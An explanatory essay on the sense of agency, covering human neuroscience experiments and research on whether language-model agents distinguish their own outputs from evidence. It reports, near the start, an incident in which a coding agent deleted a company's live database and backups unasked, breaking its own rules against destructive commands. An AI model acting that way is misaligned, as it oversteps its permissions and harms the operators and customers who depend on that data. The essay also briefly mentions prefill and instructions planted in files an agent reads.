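# Sense of agency and responsibility in AI systems that lack control over their actions

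## What the sense of agency is and how it is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it mostly in people who press keys or move their arms, and in patients who have lost the normal feeling of controlling their movements. The subject now comes up for AI systems because companies have begun to let programs built on language models send emails, buy tickets or delete files without a person's approval.

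On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it needed one command and nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was trying to get round a problem with login credentials. Did the system delete the database in the way that a person does things, or was the deletion only something that happened in it? Could such a system have anything like a person's sense of having done it? Who should answer for the lost bookings if nobody chose to lose them?

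According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers distinguish three things that ordinary speech conflates. The fact of agency is who did what. The sense of agency is the feeling of control over an action and its outcome. The judgement of agency is an explicit conclusion, such as "I did that" or "that wasn't me". In a straightforward case, the fact gives rise to the feeling and the feeling supports the judgement. For example, a woman opens a window, feels that she is cooling the room, and says so if asked. A judgement can also come from someone else and contradict what the person reports, as when a court convicts a defendant who pleads not guilty.

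Agency is a system's capacity to act, as opposed to merely having events happen in it. It is a property of the system, not a feeling. Since nobody knows whether AI systems experience anything, their "sense of agency" can safely refer only to a functional counterpart, a process that distinguishes the system's own actions and their results from everything else.

When PocketOS's engineers confronted the agent, it produced a judgement of agency, or at least a text in the form of one: "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) printed the reply and also gave a different account of the task, in which the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. If that account is right, "nobody asked" is a little too strong. Either way, the reply is weak evidence of anything like a sense of agency, because the agent wrote it afterwards,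 in answer to a question, and a model that had only read the log of somebody else's deletion could have written much the same words.

People's feeling of whether they did something can be wrong in two ways. One is a false negative, in which a person does something without feeling that they did it. Delusions of control, a symptom of schizophrenia, are the clearest example. A patient quoted in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The patient usually intended the movement. According to *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* (Frith, 2005), such patients don't try to stop the movement, but still report that alien forces are controlling it.

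Anarchic hand looks similar but is harder to classify. After damage to the front of the brain, one of the patient's hands grabs doorknobs or scribbles with a pencil, and she may hold it down with the other. She feels that she is not doing it, and since she never intended the movement, she may well be right. Her feeling is a false negative only if the act is attributed to her and not just to her hand. The case matters for machines because it shows that even when a system produces a movement that looks purposeful, it can remain unclear whether the system as a whole acted.

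A false positive is feeling that one did something one did not do, or did not intend. Some patients with frontal damage show utilisation behaviour, in which the sight of an object triggers a routine action that makes no sense in the setting. Unlike patients with an anarchic hand, they notice no conflict. When asked why he acted, a patient will give a fluent explanation that he arrived at after the act, such as that he thought the examiner wanted him to do it. According to Blakemore and colleagues, the object triggered the action and the patient wrongly experiences it as intended.

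### The comparator model

How does a brain tell what it caused from what merely happened? An early answer came from Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist, who was puzzled that the world looks still when the eyes move, although its image sweeps across the retina. Helmholtz argued that the command to move the eyes also predicts the sweep, and that the brain subtracts the predicted motion before anything reaches awareness. The comparator model extends this to action in general. Suppose a person sets out to move a hand 10 cm to the right, with invented figures to show the arithmetic:

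1. The motor areas of the brain issue a command for a 10 cm movement.
2. While the command travels to the muscles, a copy of it, the efference copy, goes to a predictive system in the brain.
3. From the copy, the predictive system (the "forward model") works out what the senses should soon report: a hand 10 cm to the right.
4. The hand moves, and vision and the nerves in the arm report where it went.
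5. The comparator subtracts the observed movement from the predicted one.
6. If the difference is zero, the person attributes the movement to herself. If it is not, something else had a part in it.

If her hand moves the predicted 10 cm, the difference is 10 − 10 = 0, and the movement feels like her own. If it moves 14 cm, the difference is 10 − 14 = −4. The hand went 4 cm further than her command would have moved it, perhaps because somebody nudged her elbow. The subtraction can therefore both sort events into "mine" and "not mine" and remove the part of a sensation that the person caused, leaving the part caused by the outside world.

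The forward model also helps control movement. Blakemore and colleagues describe how the brain can compare the predicted movement with the desired one before the hand moves, in time to correct a wrong command. It is the later comparison, between predicted and actual sensation, that bears on the sense of having caused the movement.

Real comparators tolerate some error. Frith reports that healthy people watching distorted images of their own arm movements notice the distortion only when it exceeds about 15 degrees or 150 milliseconds, and that when the image shows another person's hand, they detect the swap only about 70% of the time. A mismatch can also have an effect without reaching awareness. In an experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, people moved a robotic arm with their left hand, which made a second robotic arm stroke their right palm with foam. The experimenters secretly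 added delays of up to 300 milliseconds. Longer delays made the stroke tickle more, since the prediction no longer cancelled it, but no participant noticed a delay. The comparison can evidently change what a person feels without changing their judgment that they performed the action.

Studies of patients provide some of the best evidence for the model and also show its limits. Most people find their own touch much fainter than the same touch from somebody else. Patients with delusions of control rate the two as equally intense, as one would expect if their predictions fail to cancel the sensation. But people with damage to the parietal lobe also predict their movements badly, and they do not report that an outside force is moving them. Frith concludes that failed prediction can explain why a patient feels out of control, but not why the patient believes that another agent is in control. Frith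 suggests that patients with delusions of control also have an exaggerated sense that some agent is at work, and since it does not seem to be themselves, they conclude that it must be someone else. The evidence for this exaggerated sense was preliminary when Frith wrote.

### Intentional binding

Researchers can measure the sense of agency directly by asking people "Did you do that?", but the question is odd in most situations because nobody else could have done it. The answer is also a judgement of agency, which may not reflect the feeling. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect measures. One is how much weaker a sensation seems when people cause it themselves. The most widely used measure relies on the errors people make in judging time.

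In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks, participants pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. They reported the clock hand's position at the keypress or, in separate blocks, at the tone. In other blocks, a magnetic pulse to the brain's motor cortex made the participant's hand twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. In a control condition, the stimulator clicked over a part of the brain where it caused no movement. The researchers compared each estimate with the same person's estimate when that event occurred alone.

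| Event 250 ms before the tone | Shift in the event's perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time | Change in the perceived interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary keypress | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click with no movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

People perceived a voluntary action and the tone it produced as closer together in time, and an involuntary twitch and the same tone as further apart. Haggard and colleagues named the first effect intentional binding and speculated that the second might be how the mind disowns an event. In a second experiment, with twelve students, the shift in the tone's perceived time fell from 97 milliseconds at a 250-millisecond delay to 11 milliseconds at a 650-millisecond delay. The shift was also much smaller when the delay varied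 unpredictably from trial to trial. The groups were small, and in the first experiment every shift was smaller than the usual variation in a person's estimates, which was between 50 and 90 milliseconds.

The effect has held up across studies. Zhao, Dang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency*, pooled 75 published studies and found a modest shift of the action towards its outcome and a large shift of the outcome towards the action. Both shifts depended on how voluntary the action was. The shift of the outcome also varied with factors that have little to do with the will, such as whether the outcome was a sight or a sound, whether it was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive. The researchers separately analysed 48 brain-imaging studies that had used other measures of agency, and identified a motor network sensitive to volition, made up of the cerebellum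 and two regions that prepare movement. They think this network may underlie both shifts, and that wider brain networks may contribute only to the shift of the outcome.

It is less certain that binding measures the *sense* of agency. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, cites recent studies in which predictability, attention or merely perceiving cause and effect can produce binding, and notes that it often fails to correlate with what people say when asked directly. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reports no binding in virtual reality. At delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, the perceived interval shrank more for passive movements than for active ones. Binding also occurs when people watch someone else press the key, though a later meta-analysis cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science found it weaker than for one's own keypress. The safest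 reading is probably that binding shows the brain treating two events as an act and its effect, and that further evidence is needed to show that the act feels like one's own.

### Working out authorship afterwards

The comparator model has difficulty explaining the positive feeling "I did this". When an action goes to plan, the difference between prediction and observation is zero, so the comparator produces no signal. Neuroscientists generally assume that a conscious experience needs a neural signal behind it, so it is unclear how the absence of one could produce this feeling. People also plainly experience the expected results of their actions, and often act for the sake of them, as when they cook a good dinner to enjoy its taste. The model is much better at explaining how people notice that something was *not* their doing.

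Another difficulty is that people seem to work out their authorship after the event. Moore and Haggard (2008), in *Awareness of action*, varied how often a keypress produced a tone. When the tone was likely, the perceived time of the keypress shifted even on trials without one, so expectation alone was enough. When the tone was unlikely, the perceived time shifted only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have altered the experience of a keypress that was already over. Moore and Haggard concluded that the experience of action combines prediction with inference, in proportions that change with recent experience.

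Daniel Wegner gave inference a much larger role. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people feel they willed an act when they interpret one of their thoughts as its cause. People are more likely to make this interpretation when the thought comes shortly before the act and matches it, and when the act has no other apparent cause. On this account, the feeling is a conclusion about causes, so it can be wrong.

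To show this, they had 51 students each share a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two moved a cursor together over a picture of about 50 small toys and stopped every half minute or so. The student heard the name of a toy over headphones, and on some trials the partner, following hidden instructions, forced the cursor to stop on that toy. Students then rated how much they had intended each stop. Ratings averaged 52% for the forced stops, close to the 56% for stops the partner left to them. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after.

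There are reasons to discount this striking result somewhat. The students kept their fingers on the board throughout, so they had some part in a joint movement. The rating scale ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", so they could not answer that their partner had made it. Missing data also left only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each timing. The experiment shows that people misjudge their share in a joint action, but it is weaker evidence that they feel they willed events in which they had no part.

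Wegner also found the opposite error, in which people attribute their own actions partly to someone else. In a study with Valerie Fuller, which Wegner and Wheatley describe, students believed they were sensing a partner's tiny finger movements and answering yes-or-no questions on the partner's behalf. The students got 87% of the questions right, which can only have been their own doing because the partner could not hear the questions, but they credited the partner with 37% of the influence.

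Few researchers now treat prediction and inference as competing explanations. In the approach Kong describes as cue integration, the brain weighs motor signals, sensations and context together to infer who was responsible. The distinction still matters for AI systems, because a comparator needs a prediction derived from the system's own command, whereas inference needs only evidence about what happened, which an outside observer could also use. The PocketOS agent could have arrived at its statement "I decided" by inference alone.

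### How a language model comes to act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The server is", a model might assign 0.55 to "down", 0.25 to "running", 0.05 to "slow", and the remaining 0.15 to all other tokens. A simple routine called sampling then picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The computation repeats on the longer text, several hundred times for a one-page reply. If the routine picks "slow", this is due to the random draw, since the model gave "down" a higher probability.

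The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of existing text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly and may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for results, such as a program that passes its tests.

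Ordinary software around the model turns an assistant into an agent. The software gives the model a text list of the tools it may use and the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains such a request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This lets an agent search files, run code, use login keys and contact outside services, which distinguishes it from an ordinary chatbot, according to Live Science. In the PocketOS deletion, the model produced a short piece of text, which the software sent with an access key to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Techzine reports that the key was meant for a narrow purpose but had broad permissions. Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation.

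This loop slightly resembles the comparator because it sends something out and gets a result back, but the surrounding software makes no prediction to compare with that result. Any comparator in such an agent must have formed inside the model during training.

### Three ways of lacking control

People who say that a system of this kind has no control over its actions may have quite different things in mind.

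They may mean that the model's outputs never affected its training data. In pretraining, the model is scored on its predictions of how a document continues, but those predictions don't change the document, just as guessing the next move in a recorded chess game doesn't change the game. Web text now includes the output of earlier models, but not that of the model in training. Unlike a base model's outputs in pretraining, a human infant's movements have results from the start. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that infants' sense of agency seems to develop slowly, alongside the ability to move on purpose.

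They may mean instead that nothing selects the outputs for their effects. A base model that completes a half-written command to erase a disk does so because such commands usually end that way. It would produce the same characters whether or not it was connected to a disk. A useful test is whether the output would have been different if its consequences had been different. Post-training with rewards changes the answer somewhat, because it makes outputs more probable when similar outputs led to good results. But that selection happens during training, and it leaves open whether a model selects a command for its effects when writing it.

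Or they may mean that other people's inputs determine what the system does. The developer writes standing instructions, the user sets the task, and a web page or file that the agent reads can contain its own instructions. Someone can also write the start of the reply in advance (known as prefill), so that the model continues from words it never produced as though they were its own. The nearest human parallel is acting under orders, and experiments on coercion have found weaker intentional binding when people do so.

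A system can lack control in one of these respects and have it in another. Training may have rewarded an agent's outputs according to their effects, while a stranger's prefill may still supply the decisive words. At PocketOS, other people's inputs explain less than one might expect. By the agent's own account, its standing rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so its output went against its instructions. Whoever issued the access key made the agent's action possible, but no person decided that the agent would take it.

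## How a predictor mistakes its own outputs for evidence

All the text a model sees in pretraining comes from elsewhere, so the model has no occasion to learn that some words are its own. This is harmless while it only predicts. When it generates text, however, its own words become part of the text it continues, and it processes them like any others. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind showed that a predictor used this way can draw false conclusions from its own choices. They call these errors self-delusions.

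Suppose a model learns to drive by imitating recordings of a skilled driver, and the recordings leave out some of what the driver could see. The model can partly fill in what is missing, because a driver who brakes has probably seen something to brake for. That inference is sound when a person is driving. But when the model is driving, it may brake only because the sampling routine happened to pick that action. If it then treats its own braking as evidence, it will infer that there is probably an obstacle even though nobody saw one.

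### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The model learns from records that list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In every record, the opened box contains the prize.

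Now the model plays in the expert's place, without information about the arrangement. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the expert choosing each box, and the sampling routine picks box 1. What probability should the model now assign to finding the prize?

One option is to condition on the choice, which means using it as evidence about whatever usually causes such choices. Let *a* stand for opening box 1. The expert does this with probability 1 if the prize is there and with probability 0 if it is not, so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives:

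P(prize in box 1 | a) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Opening the box that holds the prize always yields the prize, so P(prize | a) = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for box 2, so the model would assign probability 1 to winning whichever box it opened.

But the choice came from a random draw that had no connection with the arrangement. The other option is to treat it as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probability of each arrangement at 1/2:

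P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The answer of 1/2 is right because a player with no information would win about 500 out of 1,000 games. Certainty is justified only in games where the expert chooses.

In this game, the model's overconfidence shrinks but doesn't disappear when the expert it imitates is less reliable. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, conditioning gives (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Intervening still gives 0.5, because the model has no information about which box is right.

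The distinction also applies outside games. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a farm sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Anyone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the time of year, and so about how much rain to expect. A farmer who turns it on to find out how slippery the pavement gets learns nothing about the season, because the season no longer affects whether it runs.

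### The factor that an intervention removes

Let θ stand for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for the result that the model observes afterwards. The probability of θ given all this depends on how the model treats the action:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The sum in each denominator runs over every possible value θ′ of the hidden fact and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way if θ were true. The formula for intervening omits this factor. Both formulas keep P(o | θ, a), the probability of the observed result given θ and the action. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

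The extra factor does more damage when a model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows the best arm, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The formulas then give these probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

| Moment | Conditioning | Intervening |
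| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing arm 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After winning nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

When the model conditions on its own choice, a losing pull of arm 3 raises the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best. The choice multiplies the odds on arm 3 against any other arm by six, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best than if the other arm were. The loss only divides those odds by three, so they double with every losing pull.

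In one simulated run with conditioning, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three conditioning runs, while in all three intervening runs it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but the results match the formulas' predictions.

Ortega and colleagues compare the intervention with the brain's efference copy. Both mark an event as self-produced, so that the system does not attribute it to the outside world. The parallel is looser after that, because the brain's comparator predicts a sensation and subtracts it, whereas an intervention leaves out one piece of evidence. Still, the factor that remains is the expected result of the action, which is what a forward model would supply.

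Dropping P(a | θ) is correct only if the action cannot affect the hidden fact. If someone waited until a box was chosen and then placed the prize based on that choice, opening box 1 would determine where the prize was. Language models face both situations. When a model names the heroine of its story Anna, that becomes her name, but when it names the author of a real article, it doesn't change who wrote the article. To handle its own words correctly, a model therefore needs some understanding of which facts they can affect.

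### When the problem goes away

The two formulas agree if the model can see θ, just as a player who has looked inside the boxes learns nothing more about their arrangement from anyone's choice. They also agree if the expert's choices do not depend on θ, since P(a | θ) then has the same value for every θ and cancels. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in practice wherever the model's observations reveal nearly all that the expert knew. The risk is small when a model translates a sentence in front of it and much larger when it answers questions about a document it cannot open.

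Training can also remove the problem if it includes the model's own actions. Ortega and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The trainer draws a hidden fact θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples an action of its own.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done at this point. The model incurs a penalty, which is larger the less probable it had rated that action. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action never takes place.
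4. The model's own action goes ahead and the world responds. The model incurs another penalty, larger the less probable it had rated the response. This is the factual signal.

In the box game, a model trained this way finds the frog half the time, and the penalties push its predicted chance of a prize towards 1/2. The procedure works because the model chooses without seeing θ, so its choices carry no information about θ beyond what is in its earlier observations. Ordinary learning from such data therefore gives the same answer as intervening.

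But the expert must be able to respond to whatever the model does, which a recording can't do. If the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. More recordings don't help, because all of them reflect what the experts knew. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone, which is how pretraining works.

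*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained on experts' actions can learn to act without the experts' knowledge if it trains further on the results of its own actions. The experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five were random, but the experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small model trained on the experts' games learned that the lock opens once the last switches are flipped, so it kept predicting success even when it was only guessing.

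Training the model further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, cut the gap between its predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18 on the researchers' measure. The model largely stopped predicting that its guesses would work, but it became only slightly better at finding the code, opening 17.1% of locks instead of 16.3%. Douglas and colleagues argue that the same correction happens when developers turn language models into assistants by training them on their own outputs, but they did not test this on language models.

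### Language models that build on their own mistakes

In language, the hidden fact is whatever a writer knew or intended but did not write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a user asking a model about a research paper when the model does not know who wrote it. The sampling routine happens to produce "Maxwell". People who name an author in print generally know who it was, so a name in a text is good evidence. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence and continues as though Maxwell had written the paper. A larger model would not necessarily do better, since the inference is correct for the text it learned from.

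Later experiments have found that language models do make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes remain in their context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Models were less accurate when the history contained more errors.

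Carrying forward a wrong total does not fully explain this, because the scoring counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total came before. The length of the text alone does not explain it either, since models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at the hundredth turn when the history was free of errors, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

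Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models produce the most likely continuation of the text, which after a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. This differs slightly from the prize-or-frog case, where the model treats its own choice as evidence about the world and becomes overconfident. Here, the model seems to treat its mistakes as evidence about what sort of writer is at work, and it goes on writing as that writer would. The formula covers both cases, with θ standing for the writer's competence in this one. A person who finds three mistakes in her own sums learns something about her arithmetic but doesn't get worse at it as a result.

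The problem is less frequent in ordinary conversations but easy to find. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within logged conversations between people and chatbots. Another model judged that 104 of them, or 14.3%, wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Most often, the new reply stuck to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. In 27 cases, the new reply repeated a false claim from an earlier one as true.

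Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories showed the problem when GPT-5.2 wrote them again. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the result is unsurprising, since a random encyclopedia passage contains no false fact about the user's topic to carry over. The original earlier replies came from the logs, not from GPT-5.2, so the study measures how a model treats text in the assistant's turn, whoever wrote it.

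### Agents that use tools

An agent with tools gets results back from the world, so it has a better chance of finding out that it was wrong, but it often misses that chance. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed runs on software and computer tasks. The largest group was faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, but only 35% of these were original faults. The others usually resulted from something that had gone wrong several steps earlier.

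Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs in three tests of agents. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled the effect they had found with the sums. They warn that deciding which steps in such tasks are mistakes is partly a matter of opinion.

Agents do recover from some errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in which an agent had already corrected the earlier one without help. The agents also recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. These figures come from agents that had shown they could recover, while the bleaker ones come from runs that failed, so neither gives the overall recovery rate. It's also unclear how often agents persist in an error because they treat their own actions as evidence, since they may instead overlook a warning in a long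 log.

Deleting the agent's own turns is one possible remedy for this problem, but it helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested it on coding problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. A separate program rebuilt the task from the user's messages and discarded the assistant's side, and accuracy on a set of difficult examples rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. For customer-support tasks that required tools, however, keeping the full history worked best. Removing the assistant's turns cut success to 0% for every model tested, because those turns held the only record of the tools' results.

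The formulas show why deleting an action from a system's history can be too crude. Treating the action as an intervention discards what it would have revealed about an expert's knowledge, but the system must still know what it did to interpret the result, and the action may also have changed the environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of a mistake from its lasting effect, which earlier experiments with planted errors could not do because they had no environment to affect. An agent that has deleted a file and lost the record of doing so may well act as though the file still exists.

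### Speaker labels and further training

Chat systems label every turn with its speaker, so the text indicates which turns are supposed to be the model's own. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed word and the same word produced as an intervention as two different symbols, and in principle speaker labels are enough to mark that difference. But the model still has to learn what to do with the labels.

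In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning a model reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in its own turn. A model that treated its own turn as an intervention would give the error there no weight, and should correct it at least as readily as a user's.

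The models may have been imitating polished answers rather than treating the error as true, since Tsui found that the examples used to train such assistants hardly ever show a writer correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui planted the errors by prefill, so the experiment tests the effect of labelling text as the model's own, not the effect of the model having written it. When models saw errors they had actually made repeated in a user's message, they corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

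Labels may also matter less than they appear to. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell a developer's instructions from a user's text. The models often relied on the type of task, or on how close the passage was to the beginning, instead of the label. Telling a model what to disregard also has limits. In *Agentic Context Management*, the program that worked out what the user wanted did worse when it could see the assistant's replies, even when told to rely only on the user's requirements.

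Further training seems to help more, even when the examples are not the model's own. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76.0% in one model by training it on 5,306 examples written by a different model, most of which contained errors and their corrections. Training with rewards, which does use the model's own outputs, may help too. Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which developers train in this way to reason at length before answering, kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest that rewards direct a model towards succeeding at the task and away from continuing the text. But the models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have been ignoring their past outputs rather than handling them correctly. That is good enough for sums that a model can redo from the start, but an agent that has changed something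 has to take its past actions into account. GPT-5.2, a later model that also reasons before answering, still carried over material wrongly in one reply out of seven.

### Control and experience

A system that acts without full information must treat its outputs as interventions to control anything reliably. Otherwise it may keep choosing the wrong action with growing confidence. Treating outputs as interventions separates what the system did from what it found out, which is part of what a functional counterpart of the sense of agency has to do.

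Even a simple system can avoid treating its own actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues note that control engineers routinely meet this requirement, because their models treat the action as an input set from outside. A program that plays the slot machine correctly needs five stored probabilities and a rule for updating them after each pull. Nobody supposes that such a program feels like the author of its pulls, so a language model that handled its outputs equally well would not have shown that it feels anything. Failing the requirement would not show that a model lacks experiences either, since patients with delusions of control attribute their own movements to someone else and plainly have experiences.

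## How further training changes the way a model treats its own text

A base model can continue a detective's monologue, a court judgment or a recipe. In 2022, people writing online about AI safety began calling such models simulators. A simulator works like the laws of a small world. It determines what any character in that world would say or do next, but is not itself a character.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) used this idea to describe chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argued that a chatbot plays whatever part the preceding text implies, and that the range of possible characters narrows as the conversation goes on. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, while a chatbot only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates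 the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers, because it never chose one. The paper describes the simulator behind the characters as having "no agency of its own".

They were mainly discussing base models, and they admitted that the difference between acting and playing someone who acts matters less once the character can send emails. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the view to post-trained models. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. They leave open whether the model has any goals beyond the character's.

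Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggest that post-training may also change the model's relationship to the character. Developers usually train a model only on the Assistant's turns, and they often select answers because they are useful or correct, whether or not they are likely. A model trained this way might come to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions, which the paper calls enaction. If so, it should be able to tell when the text so far is its own, and its predictions should become more confident when it is. It should also have firmer plans about what to write, even when many answers would be acceptable.

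### Confidence on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured confidence as entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, in units called nats. For two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and for four equally likely options, this gives:

H = −(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.06

H = −4 × (0.25 × ln 0.25) ≈ 1.39

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy, about 1.06 in the first case and 4 in the second. A model with low entropy is confident but may still be wrong.

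The post-trained model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, equivalent to barely more than one option at a typical token. Its median on ordinary web text was 1.74 nats, equivalent to between five and six options. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the web pages also differed from the replies in subject, style and layout.

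A second experiment was better controlled. Five post-trained models from different developers, including Llama, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to make a good cup of coffee. G. and Lindsey then had Llama process every answer as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. At each token they measured the entropy of Llama's predictions, or how widely the predictions were spread. Entropy was lowest on Llama's own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn.

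To check whether Llama simply writes more predictable prose than the others, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models process all five models' answers. Each model was most confident on its own answers, whereas if Llama's prose were more predictable, every model should have been most confident on Llama's. The result was the same when the researchers told all five models to play a pirate, both when writing and when reading. In tests of Llama alone, entropy was lower when it played the same character while writing and reading, and lowest when that character was the ordinary Assistant.

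According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. But in the comparison by size, models with about 2 billion weights showed almost no difference between their own answers and other models' answers. The gap grew with size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion weights, so the abstract's ratio can't apply to the smallest models in this comparison.

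### Which stage of training matters

The base version of Llama showed no such gap, but that result is weaker than it seems because the base model processed the same set of answers, and those counted as "its own" came from its post-trained version. G. and Lindsey avoided this problem in a test on OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion weights whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. They had each version process its own writing and that of other models.

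| Version of OLMo-3 | What the latest stage trained it to do | Entropy on its own text in the Assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Predict existing text | About the same as on others' text | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Imitate example conversations | Lower | Higher |
| After direct preference optimisation | Favour the better of two given answers | Lower | Lower |
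| After reinforcement learning | Produce answers that pass an automatic check | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

Only the last of these stages trains the model on what it has just produced. The earlier stages use example conversations and pairs of answers from elsewhere, yet they were enough to create the gap. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a model learns to recognise its actions by acting and seeing the results. G. and Lindsey suggest that the choice of training examples, or training only on the Assistant's turns, may matter more. They also think training on a model's own outputs might still produce a different kind of recognition from the one they measured.

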